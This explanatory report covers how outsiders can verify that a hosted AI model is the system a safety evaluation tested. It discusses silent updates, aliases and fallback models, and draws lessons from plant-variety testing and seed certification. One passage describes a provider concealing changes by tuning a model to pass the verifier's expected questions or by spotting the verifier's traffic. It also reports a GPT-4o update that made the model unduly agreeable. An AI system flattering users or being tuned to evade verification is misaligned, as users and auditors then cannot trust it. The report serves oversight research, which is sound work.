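# Verifying that a deployed AI model is the same system that was evaluated

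## What "the same system" means and why an evaluation depends on it

A safety evaluation is a set of tests that measure what an AI model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it will help someone build a weapon or how often it misleads its users. Developers publish the results in documents called system cards, and regulators, customers and researchers rely on them for months afterward. Few of these people have a copy of the model. Most use it through a product name, such as GPT-4o or Claude, by sending text to a company's computers and reading the reply. Verifying a deployed model means checking that the system now running under that name is the one the evaluators tested.

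The core of such a system is its *weights*, the numbers that a model learned in training. One fixed set of weights is a *checkpoint*. The *served system* is the weights together with the instructions, filters and software around them. The *provider* is whoever runs that system, either the model's developer or another company that hosts it. The *verifier* is whoever wants to check it, such as a government regulator or a paying customer.

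Suppose an auditor reports that a model refuses 98% of a list of dangerous requests. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) splits such a claim into two assertions. The first, about substance, is that some configuration of the model refused 98% of the list. The second, about reference, is that people who use the model under the same name now reach that configuration. Even if the auditor measured the refusals perfectly, the report is of little use to a customer who cannot tell which system it describes.

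Conventional software rarely has this problem. A security notice names version 1.4.2 of a program, the publisher doesn't change that version after release, and anyone can look up which version is running. Hosted AI lacks what Ristea and Mavroudis call *stable* resolution. A name *resolves* to a configuration, and the resolution is stable over some context (a stretch of time, a region, a group of users) if every query within that context reaches the same configuration. It is unstable if one name leads to more than one "materially different" configuration, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which differences are material. Providers patch software and replace machines constantly, so an evaluation would expire within a week if every patch voided it, but if no change ever did, a provider could replace the whole model and keep the certificate.

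### The layers behind one name

A request to a hosted model goes through roughly these steps. A router decides which machine, and sometimes which model, will handle it. The provider's software adds standing instructions, called a *system prompt*, before the user's text, and the user normally never sees them. Classifiers, usually smaller models that look for dangerous requests, may block the request or send it elsewhere. A retrieval component may add documents, and tools may let the model search the web or run code. The weights then turn all the text so far into a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one token from those probabilities according to its sampling settings, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Numerical precision, serving software and hardware affect the arithmetic throughout. A final filter may check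 the answer before it reaches the user.

Any of this can change while the public name stays the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the changes by layer. Model-layer changes alter the weights, through further training or through *quantization*, storing the weights at lower numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run. System-layer changes affect prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing and the amount of computation a request may use. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API (the interface other programs use to send requests), as well as switches between models mid-conversation. They observe that current rules apply mostly to the weights, while many of the changes happen elsewhere. A change is a *silent update* if it affects behaviour and the provider does not publicly tie it to a named version and date, even if the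 weights stay the same.

A *snapshot* is a version of a model that the provider describes as fixed and that users can request by its own name, which often includes a date. An *alias* is a name that the provider may point at a new snapshot at any time.

The strongest models from the AI company Anthropic show how much can vary on a single set of weights. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 9 November, describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes them more exactly as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". It also states which configuration each evaluation concerned.

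When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older and less capable model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, can answer in its place. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) collected Anthropic's figures on the effects. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of 66 technical tasks on subjects other than cybersecurity, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its safeguards intervened. In one series of simulated attacks, the safeguards diverted 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through an answer from the fallback model, and none came through Fable 5.1's own 2,826 answers. A verifier who had confirmed only Fable 5.1's weights would have missed the fallback model that let the attacks through.

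Safeguards also change faster than weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement for the first models of this line, is dated 9 June. According to the system card's changelog, Anthropic had changed how one of the safeguards behaved by 11 June. The company then temporarily withdrew Fable 5 and brought it back under the same name with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, which runs its own benchmarks, measured the returned model at 54.8% on a set of software tasks, roughly ten points below its June score. According to paddo, an outside tester traced the loss to the classifier and found the weights unchanged. Benchmark scores can support the finding about the classifier, but they can't establish that two sets of weights are identical.

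Testers had to decide whether to score Fable 5 alone or together with Opus 4.8, which could answer the questions Fable 5 refused. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 could step in. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to ninety-fourth. Both scores are accurate for the systems they describe.

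### Before launch, over time, across providers

Auditors often get early access to a model and write their report before launch, and the public later receives a model under the same name. The released model can differ from the tested one, as happened with Meta's Llama 4, although that test measured popularity, not safety. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, and advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, but many readers thought the score was for the model they could download. When LMArena added the released model, it ranked 32nd.

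A system can also change while its name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. In April 2025 users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the behaviour to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and rolled the update back within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. Researchers who had evaluated it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held, and a verifier who tested it only before and after the episode would probably have found nothing wrong.

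The Grok case had more serious consequences. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and a bipartisan coalition of American state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed as the remedy. A regulator needs to identify both to confirm the repair, because a clean test result from the current system is weak evidence that the fault is gone if nobody has identified the version that had it.

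The question also arises when several companies offer the same model at once. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has public weights, so any hosting company may serve it. Abraham and Bucknall found that the host Together AI served it in MXFP4, a format that uses about four bits per weight, while the host Groq did not disclose its precision. By default, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own API does not apply. An evaluation on one host may not carry over to another, and customers cannot tell from the shared name whether it does. Some hosts may go further and practise *substitution*, which means serving a different model, or an altered copy, under the claimed model's name.

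Ristea and Mavroudis treat routine maintenance as the usual reason a deployed system differs from the evaluated one, and deliberate concealment as a separate, harder case. A provider concealing a change tunes the new version to match the old one on the questions it expects the verifier to ask. They argue that even unlimited queries do not help the verifier in this case. Whether the concealment works depends largely on whether the provider can guess the questions or distinguish the verifier's traffic from other users'.

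### Hashes, sampling and statistical tests

Checking the weights is easy for anyone who has the file. A *cryptographic hash* is a function that turns a file of any length into a short string, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 scheme. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An evaluator can therefore publish a checkpoint's hash without revealing the checkpoint, and anyone who later has the file can recompute the hash and compare. The comparison shows only whether two files are exactly the same, so a quantized copy fails it even if it behaves almost identically. A matching hash also doesn't verify the system prompt or the classifiers.

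Most verifiers have only answers to go on, and answers vary even when nothing has changed, because the software draws each token at random. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token i the raw score z_i, the software computes

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

as that token's probability. With two candidate tokens scored 2 and 1, the leader has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. As T approaches zero the figure approaches 100%, and software usually treats a setting of 0 as an instruction to take the top token every time. Even then two runs can differ. Small rounding differences between machines can tip a near tie, and after one different token the rest of the text may go another way. Nor does temperature 0 keep a snapshot in service. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, it reduces variation within a snapshot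 and offers no guarantee that the provider will still be running the same one next month.

A statistical test is designed to distinguish real change from chance variation. It starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the served system still behaves as it did at the evaluation, and reports a difference only if the new answers would be improbable if that were true. Its *false alarm rate* is how often it reports a difference when there is none, and its *power* is how often it reports a difference when there is one.

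Suppose the evaluated model answered "yes" to a prompt half the time over a very long run of trials. The verifier puts the prompt to the served system 100 times, having decided beforehand to report a change at 39 yeses or fewer, or at 61 or more. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces such a count about 3.5% of the time. If the true rate has risen to 60%, the test detects the rise only about 46% of the time. With 400 answers and limits of 179 and 221, the false alarm rate stays near 4%, while the test's power, its chance of detecting that rise, climbs to about 98%. The absence of an alarm therefore means little unless the verifier knows the power of the test. Repeating the test also adds false alarms, and a verifier who runs the 100-answer version every week should expect nearly two a year.

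By the same arithmetic, the scores alone are only suggestive evidence that the 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is real. Each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of about two points, which is why paddo considers the gap real. But if the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Anthropic's footnote is better evidence, because it traces the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

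### What a verifier can see

Someone with an ordinary account sees text, response times, any labels the provider attaches, and the public documentation. They can use these to compare behaviour, which is what an evaluation measures, but they see only the combined effect of the system's layers. A rise in refusals looks much the same whether the cause is new weights, a new system prompt or a stricter classifier.

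Some APIs also return token probabilities, which make small changes much easier to detect than text alone does. If the probability of a top token falls from 73% to 70%, a verifier who sees only text needs about 1,750 answers for an 80% chance of noticing. A verifier who sees the probabilities may need only one response, if the normal variation between machines is well below three percentage points. The verifier still cannot tell from the shift what caused it, and providers can decline to return the probabilities.

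A verifier with the weights can compute a hash, compare two checkpoints number by number, or run the evaluated model on separate machines to see how it would have answered. These checks don't show which model the provider's servers are running, so a verifier can hold the exact checkpoint from the evaluation and still not know whether the provider deployed it. Finding out requires either inferring it from the deployed system's outputs or getting signed evidence from the machines that run it.

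Auditors will soon face these limits. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) cites the news site Semafor's description of the underlying accord as nonbinding. Still, each auditor will have to state which system a finding applies to and how long it remains valid. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. At that pace, an audit of the current version would cover the latest release for only about ten weeks, even if no safeguard changed in that time.

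Plant variety examiners face a similar problem. They grow a breeder's new wheat and record its characteristics, and years later somebody has to decide whether a farmer's seed still belongs to the variety that passed. The seed cannot match exactly, because plants of one variety differ a little and every seed lot comes from a new generation. Examiners therefore had to settle which differences count, how many deviant plants a field may contain and what material to keep for later comparison. The analogy is limited because a provider can adjust a model to suit the test, and wheat cannot adjust itself in this way. But the examiners' rules have been used for decades, and AI auditors have no rules that are as well tested.

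## How plant examiners fix a variety's identity and check the seed on sale

A plant variety is a named type within a crop species, such as a particular wheat or pea. Breeders can obtain exclusive rights to sell a new variety, much as inventors obtain patents, but a national authority must first establish what the variety is. Many authorities follow the rules of an intergovernmental organisation called UPOV, the International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants. UPOV's *General Introduction to the Examination of Distinctness, Uniformity and Stability* (2002) sets out three conditions. The variety must be *distinct*, or clearly different from every variety already commonly known. It must also be *uniform*, with plants that resemble one another closely enough, and *stable*, with characteristics that survive repeated propagation. Examiners abbreviate these conditions to DUS and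 test them mainly by growing the plants.

The UPOV Convention, the treaty behind these rules, defines a variety by "the expression of the characteristics" that its genes produce, so an examiner identifies it by what can be observed in the plant. Whether the variety is worth growing is a separate question. For field peas in the United Kingdom, a different trial measures what officials call value for cultivation and use.

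### From a bag of peas to an official description

The British rules for peas are in a technical protocol, *Great Britain & Northern Ireland Variety Lists / UK Plant Breeders’ Rights* (2026). A breeder with a new field pea sends 3 kilograms of untreated seed to a test centre in Edinburgh and fills in a questionnaire about the variety. Examiners work through a list of 60 characteristics. Some have a few possible states, such as leaflets, which are absent or present, and pod colour, which is yellow, green, blue-green or purple. Others vary continuously, such as stem length, and examiners either grade them on a scale or measure them on 20 plants. The list also includes time of flowering, the type of starch grain in the seed and resistance to three diseases. It sets in advance how many plants to examine for each characteristic and how large a difference must be to count.

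The candidate has to differ from every variety in a reference collection. The collection covers all varieties with British breeders' rights, everything under test at the same time, and varieties from countries with a comparable climate. Nobody could grow them all side by side every year, so examiners first use the questionnaire to sort peas into groups. A pea without leaflets clearly differs from every pea that has them, so examiners need to compare it in the field only with other peas that lack leaflets.

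The examiners sow the candidate and the varieties most similar to it in the same field between late March and early May. The standard layout has 440 plants of each variety, split equally between two plots, with the varieties identified by code and arranged in random order. They record observations from about six weeks after sowing until the peas are ready to harvest. The trial normally runs for two seasons, with a third if the candidate's distinctness is still in doubt.

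For a characteristic with separate states, a difference of one state is usually enough. Measured characteristics are harder, because a dry spring may shorten one pea more than another. The standard method, Combined Over-Years Distinctness, averages each variety over the seasons and requires the difference between two averages to exceed

t × √(2M / n)

Here n is the number of seasons, and M measures how irregularly the varieties shift relative to one another from year to year. The pea examiners take the multiplier t from statistical tables, choosing it so that two identical varieties would appear different in any one measurement only 2% of the time. Suppose a trial has 21 pea varieties, M is 3 square centimetres, and the candidate's stems average 4 centimetres longer than those of the most similar variety. After two seasons the threshold is about 4.4 centimetres, so the difference is too small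 to count the candidate as distinct. After three seasons the threshold is about 3.4 centimetres, and the same difference is enough.

If a breeder's new pea matches an existing variety on every listed characteristic, the breeder can propose another characteristic. A national committee must approve the addition, and the new pea must be uniform and stable in that characteristic as well.

A successful application leaves two records, an official description that gives the variety's state for each characteristic and the seed itself. The examiners sow only a small portion of the seed the breeder sent, and the test centre stores the rest under controlled conditions as the variety's *definitive* stock. The description depends partly on the season and place in which it was made, but a later examiner can grow the stored seed next to whatever is in question.

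### Uniformity and stability

UPOV's *Examining Uniformity* (2019) uses the same standard to identify atypical plants within a variety as to tell varieties apart. A plant is an *off-type* if an examiner can clearly distinguish it from the variety in any characteristic used in the distinctness test. Differences without a genetic cause don't count, such as a pea plant growing slightly short in poor soil.

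How much variation examiners accept depends on how the crop reproduces. Peas fertilise themselves, so their offspring vary little, and a plot of 440 plants may contain no more than eight off-types. Crops that pollinate one another vary so much from plant to plant that examiners cannot pick out individual off-types. Instead, they measure the spread of the whole population and compare it with the spread in similar varieties that authorities have already accepted. If examiners count between nine and fourteen off-types in a pea plot in the first season, the breeder may send cleaner seed, and the examiners grow it beside the original to check that it is the same variety.

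Stability is closest to the problem this report's evaluators face, because it concerns whether a thing remains what it was when it was tested. UPOV's *Examining Stability* (2011) describes how several countries test it. In Australia, bean breeders supply two seed samples from different cycles of propagation. Examiners sow them side by side and accept the variety as stable if the plants match in all relevant characteristics. New Zealand requires the apple trees in its tests to come from at least the second cycle of propagation, so that examiners never judge the variety on the original mutated branch alone.

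French examiners test the parent lines of maize by producing the next generation. In the first year, they sow part of the breeder's seed and self-pollinate plants grown from it. In the second year, they sow seed from six of the resulting ears, one row per ear, next to a two-row plot of the breeder's original seed. They compare every characteristic, and the line passes if at least five of the six rows match the plot. Most maize on sale is a hybrid, a cross between such lines. For a hybrid, the examiners check that each parent line is stable and that the seed on offer comes from the stated cross.

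Stability is one of the three parts of the treaty's definition, but UPOV acknowledges that authorities do not usually run stability tests whose results are as certain as those for distinctness and uniformity. Based on experience, it advises that for many types of variety, one that has proved uniform can also be considered stable. The British pea examiners follow this approach, accepting a variety as stable when nothing in the different seed samples or trials suggests otherwise.

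This should work in peas because they fertilise themselves. A pea plant with two different versions of a gene produces mixed offspring, some of which may look different, but each generation of self-fertilisation halves the share of such plants. If several hundred plants all look alike, the line has probably stopped producing mixed offspring, and its descendants should look alike too. The reasoning fails for hybrid maize, whose plants are very uniform but bear seed that grows into varied plants. Under the Convention, examiners judge the stability of such crops at the end of each full breeding cycle, after the breeder has crossed the parents again.

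UPOV's other safeguard is that the authority can cancel a breeder's right if the breeder can no longer supply material that fits the variety's description, which will happen sooner or later if the variety is unstable. Even a stable variety needs continuing work, because breeders have to keep selecting plants that are true to the variety for their seed stock. The rule makes the person who profits from the variety responsible for that work.

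### When the reference sample itself grows old

When a definitive stock runs low from use in trials, or its seed starts to deteriorate with age, the Edinburgh centre asks the variety's maintainer for more. To check that the new seed is the same variety without relying on the maintainer's word, examiners sow it beside the old seed for one season, or at most two. If they can't tell the plots apart by eye, the new seed may become the definitive stock. If they see differences, they take measurements and accept the new seed if none of the differences is statistically significant at the 2% level. The new seed must also be uniform enough.

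A maintainer whose sample fails this test may send one more. If that also fails, the centre deletes the variety from its reference collection and the authorities review its place on the lists of approved varieties.

Seed of the right variety will sometimes fail by chance. With 20 independent measurements, two samples of the same variety would show at least one difference at the 2% level about a third of the time. The actual figure should be lower, because many of the measurements are correlated (long leaflets tend to be wide) and because examiners start measuring only after they have seen a difference. The pea protocol also lets a technical officer set a difference aside as the effect of soil or cultivation. A small real change, on the other hand, may not reach statistical significance, and the altered seed then becomes the standard for later comparisons. Over a series of replacements, a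 variety could in principle drift some distance from the original without failing any single comparison.

The centre also uses the definitive stock to check that a performance trial tested the right pea variety. When a breeder supplies the trial seed separately, the centre asks for evidence of how it is related to the definitive stock and grows both, examining them from first emergence to maturity. If the trial sample looks clearly different, the centre does not accept it as the candidate variety, unless the technical officer attributes the difference to growing conditions.

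### Certification and control plots

Registration establishes what the variety is, but a farmer who buys a sack of it years later also needs to know whether the seed in the sack is that variety. Growers multiply the breeder's small stock over several generations in ordinary fields before the seed reaches the farmer. Along the way, pollen can drift in from a neighbouring crop, plants from last year's crop can come up among this year's, and a badly cleaned machine can mix two varieties.

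The main international system for checking such seed is the OECD Seed Schemes, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development set up in 1958. According to the OECD's *Boosting Productivity and Trade Through Seed Certification* (2025), 64 countries take part, and the schemes certified 880 million kilograms of seed in 2022/23. Each country names an authority to run the schemes. To be eligible, a variety must have passed its DUS tests and have an official name, an acceptable value for cultivation and a representative seed sample held by an officially supervised body, according to *OECD seed schemes*, a guide from the French seed industry association SEMAE.

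Certification depends on two kinds of reference seed. The *Definitive Sample* is the seed from the original examination and is the final reference for the variety's identity. The *Standard Sample* is the seed that a certifying authority sows in its own fields for comparison, and it must match the Definitive Sample. The Edinburgh centre supplies reference seed to other official testing and certification bodies, including those abroad, on the written condition that they use it only as a reference and do not pass it on.

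Authorities certify seed by the *seed lot*, a stated quantity of seed with one origin and one identifying number. A trained sampler, following official rules, draws small amounts from many parts of the lot and combines them, so the seed company doesn't choose what the authority sees. Workers seal the containers and attach official labels, which the OECD calls "passports" for trade. The label and the sample then both match the contents of the containers, which nobody can change without breaking a seal.

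The authority sows its sample in a *control plot*, beside a plot of the Standard Sample. In *pre-control*, the sample comes from seed that a grower will multiply further, and the plot grows no later than the crop from the same lot. In England and Wales, seed companies send samples of this seed to NIAB, a crop research organisation in Cambridge. NIAB's *OECD certification* explains that staff watch the plots throughout the season and share what they see with the company and the official inspector. If a plot shows serious contamination or raises doubts about the variety's identity, they can order an extra inspection of the crop while it is still standing.

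In *post-control*, the sample comes from a finished, labelled lot. The result usually arrives too late to stop a farmer from sowing the seed. Post-control mainly serves to check the earlier work, since a bad plot means that an inspection, a label or a cleaning step went wrong. The International Seed Testing Association (ISTA) lists three years of post-control results and the use of standard samples in the plots among the requirements for a country to join the schemes.

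A plot fails on *identity* if the plants as a whole are not the variety on the label, perhaps because someone switched two sacks. It fails on *purity* if the variety is right but too many individual plants are something else. Twenty plants may be enough to reveal a wrong variety, but finding one stray plant in a thousand takes a large plot.

The OECD (2021) reported that 4.2% of post-control tests failed in 2020/21, 0.6% on identity and 3.6% on purity. In the OECD's figures for 2023, 2.7% failed, 0.4% on identity and 2.3% on purity. About one failure in seven concerned identity in both periods, so a buyer of certified seed is much more likely to get a contaminated lot of the right variety than a lot of the wrong variety.

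The OECD concludes that the schemes work well. The low rates support that, but they include only faults that a control plot can reveal. A different variety that looks just like the named one in the field would pass, and seed sold outside the schemes with a forged label never reaches a control plot.

### Why DNA tests have not replaced the field

A laboratory can compare plants at chosen points in their DNA, called *markers*, in far less time than a growing season, but authorities give markers a supporting role. UPOV's *Guidance on the Use of Biochemical and Molecular Markers* (2020) accepts them for two purposes.

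The first is to stand in for a characteristic on the list, if examiners have verified that the marker reliably predicts it. For example, a tomato plant can resist a strain of tomato mosaic virus through either of two genes, Tm1 or Tm2. There is a good marker for the resistant forms of Tm2 but no reliable one for Tm1. If a breeder says a tomato is resistant and the marker confirms it, the examiner can skip the traditional test, in which staff expose plants to the virus. If the marker test finds no resistant form of Tm2, the tomato may still be resistant through Tm1, so the examiner has to run the traditional test. The examiner must also run it when the breeder describes the variety as susceptible.

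The second purpose is to decide which varieties examiners need to compare in the field. French maize examiners had about 3,000 lines in their collection and about 350 new ones to compare with them. They grew 504 pairs of lines side by side and had experts score how similar the two lines in each pair looked. They also computed a genetic distance for each pair from 60 markers, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Every pair the experts judged similar or very close had a distance of 0.15 or less. The examiners therefore now skip the field comparison when two lines differ moderately in their recorded characteristics and have a genetic distance of at least 0.2. They can also skip it without genetic evidence when two lines differ greatly in appearance, but they never skip it because of genetic distance alone.

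Part of the reason is that the law defines a variety by the characteristics its plants express, so a difference in DNA that changes nothing in the plant can't make a new variety. Otherwise, somebody could take a successful pea, find or introduce a trivial genetic difference, and register the result as new. Markers also sample only a few points in the DNA, so two lines that match at 60 of them may still differ in a gene for flower colour. Even a marker for the right gene can mislead if the gene is present but inactive, which is why UPOV wants authorities to check that the link between the marker and the characteristic still holds. Under the OECD's guidelines for seed certification, laboratory methods likewise supplement control plots.

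UPOV's *Molecular Techniques* (2026) reports a survey in which 21 of the 39 members that replied used markers. UPOV, the OECD and ISTA have begun work on common sets of markers for identifying varieties, which would let a laboratory in one country check a result from another. UPOV has also drafted rules for validating new markers, which its *Development of Guidance and Information Materials* (2026) put on the agenda for the council's meeting of 23 October 2026. Under the draft, a marker test would have to give the same result when repeated and in different laboratories before it could replace a field observation.

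### What carries over to AI models

The order of events is the most useful thing for AI auditors to copy. The authority obtains a sample before the variety goes on sale, stores it out of the breeder's reach, and decides which characteristics count before any dispute begins. Few evaluations of hosted models preserve anything comparable. An auditor who keeps only a report has something like the official description. Arranging for an independent body to hold the weights, system prompt and settings gives the auditor something closer to the definitive stock, and makes it possible to run the evaluated system again later.

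Examiners also compare old and new seed by growing them in the same field in the same season, so that both get the same weather. A verifier can likewise send the same prompts on the same day to the served system and to a reference copy. Comparing today's answers with ones recorded last year is a weaker test, because new software or hardware may account for part of the difference.

Llama 4 Maverick did not go through an equivalent of the check on performance-trial seed. Under the pea examiners' procedure, someone would have had to show that the released model matched the experimental one before the experimental model's leaderboard score could count for the released model.

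The distinction between identity and purity is useful for models as well. A provider may serve the right model to most users but send a fraction of requests to a cheaper one. A verifier who sends twenty prompts will probably recognise the main model but may never get a response from the other. Claude Fable 5.1 passes some flagged requests to an older model by design, so its verifier also needs to know the substitution rate assumed in the evaluation.

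Any shortcut for recognising a model needs the kind of evidence that UPOV asks for with DNA markers. If a verifier infers that a system's safety behaviour is unchanged because it still gives the expected answers to a few fixed prompts, the verifier needs evidence that those answers change when the safety behaviour changes. When the link is only partial, the tomato rule applies, and the verifier returns to the full evaluation if the result is inconclusive.

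Some of the examiners' difficulties disappear with software. A variety's reference stock ages and has to be replaced with new stock that can only resemble it, whereas anyone who holds a model checkpoint can copy it exactly and confirm the copy by its hash decades later. A verifier checking only the weights therefore doesn't have to allow for natural variation or guard against slow drift from one reference sample to the next.

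The other differences make the verifier's work harder. A farmer can send some of the seed to a laboratory, but a user of a hosted model has only its answers. Uniformity also doesn't indicate stability in a model. A pea line that looks alike across hundreds of plants is likely to breed true for genetic reasons, but a model that answers consistently today may behave differently tomorrow because its provider can replace it. A sealed seed lot stays as it was when it was sampled, so post-control can take a whole season and still describe the seed in the sack. A provider can change a system prompt, a classifier or the weights within minutes, so even a perfect match describes the system only at the time of the test, unless some safeguard prevents or reveals later changes, as the seal does for the seed.

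## Following the published record from evaluation to served version

A certified seed lot has a number that can be traced to a tested sample. For a hosted AI model, the nearest equivalent is the model name that a developer puts in each API request. A verifier can therefore start by finding the exact name of the evaluated version in the safety report and sending a request under that name to see whether the API accepts it. The verifier then looks for evidence that the system answering is the one in the report.

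Abraham and Bucknall turned this into a procedure with four possible results. The chain from report to served system is established if the report names a unique version, the API still accepts that name, and the report describes its methods well enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The other three results are an unspecified version, an inaccessible version, and an underspecified methodology.

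### Tracing GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a forty-page system card that gives safety scores by category for several variants. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the card calls the evaluated systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The API uses different names. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, a page in its developer documentation, lists an alias, gpt-5, and one snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07. The page describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version" so that behaviour stays consistent.

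A verifier can infer how some of these names match. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) says that GPT-5 in ChatGPT combines a reasoning model, a non-reasoning model and a router. The API's gpt-5 is the reasoning model, and developers can use ChatGPT's non-reasoning model as gpt-5-chat-latest. So gpt-5-thinking presumably corresponds to gpt-5, and gpt-5-main to gpt-5-chat-latest. OpenAI built the non-reasoning model separately, so setting gpt-5's reasoning to its minimum does not reproduce it, and safety scores for one model don't apply to the other.

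The system card does not specify which dated snapshot produced its scores. The API offers only one snapshot of the reasoning model, so a verifier might reasonably guess that it was the one tested, but developers sometimes test one version and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick.

The non-reasoning model is harder to trace because gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias with no dated snapshot that users could request. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, someone planning academic work asked the company to publish one. The poster didn't mind if OpenAI kept the system prompt secret, as long as the model's behaviour did not change after researchers published their results.

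OpenAI will shut down gpt-5 and its snapshot on 11 December 2026, and its API reference gives 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5-chat-latest. After these dates, a verifier who doubts a score in the system card will be unable to retest the models through the standard API, although OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity. OpenAI's policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but the same page shows only three months for GPT-4.1. An auditor who expects to need a model's answers for later comparison has to record them before the shutdown. The API's list of models includes an optional shutdown date for each one, so a verifier can monitor the deadlines automatically.

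### The Silent Updates Scorecard

GPT-5 is a fairly typical case. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which covers nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety reports, plus four more for the seven hosts it also covers.

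One person scored every company using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore the companies. If all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
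| Publishes safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documents a snapshot that users can request | 5 |
| Permits outside benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias currently reaches | 2 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety report | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider trace a response to its evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a particular model version | 0 |

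OpenAI has the most points, 23 out of 37. Cohere has the highest percentage, 62.9% against OpenAI's 62.2%, because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere. Such small differences mean little because one person did the scoring, and Abraham and Bucknall have not measured how closely a second scorer would agree. The zeros are more reliable, since a single counterexample would have disproved them. They concern only disclosure, and a company may keep excellent records without publishing them.

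Anthropic is the partial exception. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company evaluated the final released snapshot, and the API accepts that snapshot's name. But some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest Anthropic obtained across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. These scores are cautious estimates of how dangerous the model could be, but an outsider can't reproduce them by querying the released version.

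No company passed the tracing test because the model name in an API response is only the provider's claim about which version it used. Public documents offer no way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind that name match those in the report. Checking this would require something like a signed statement from the hardware. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reviewed documentation from seven developers and six hosts and likewise found none that met its full chain-of-custody criterion.

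Even accurate records can be easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes Claude Fable 5's results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks after flagging science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log event, not in the response, so a tester who read only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

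Companies publish less about the versions behind their chatbots than about those behind their APIs. Of the seven companies that Abraham and Bucknall scored on this, none discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers. A regulator who finds a fault in a chatbot therefore can't tell from the documents whether products that other companies built on the API have the same fault. Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but most entries concern new models and prices, and only two companies flag changes that affect safety.

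### Snapshots and aliases in practice

The release behind some aliases changes often. DeepSeek has offered its model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months. Because DeepSeek published these changes, a reader who knows the date of an old evaluation can work out which release it covered.

This only works if the provider publishes the date of each change as well as the alias's current target. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked when the alias gpt-4o began pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. A reply listed each alias's target at the time but gave no start dates. OpenAI does announce some alias targets. Its *Changelog* for 9 July 2026 states that the alias gpt-5.6 routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol.

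A verifier can't always tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or an alias. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same form but refers to a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with that generation. Anthropic's documentation lists as a common misconception the belief that the newer names get repointed to newer snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall describe the change correctly in one passage but use claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in another.

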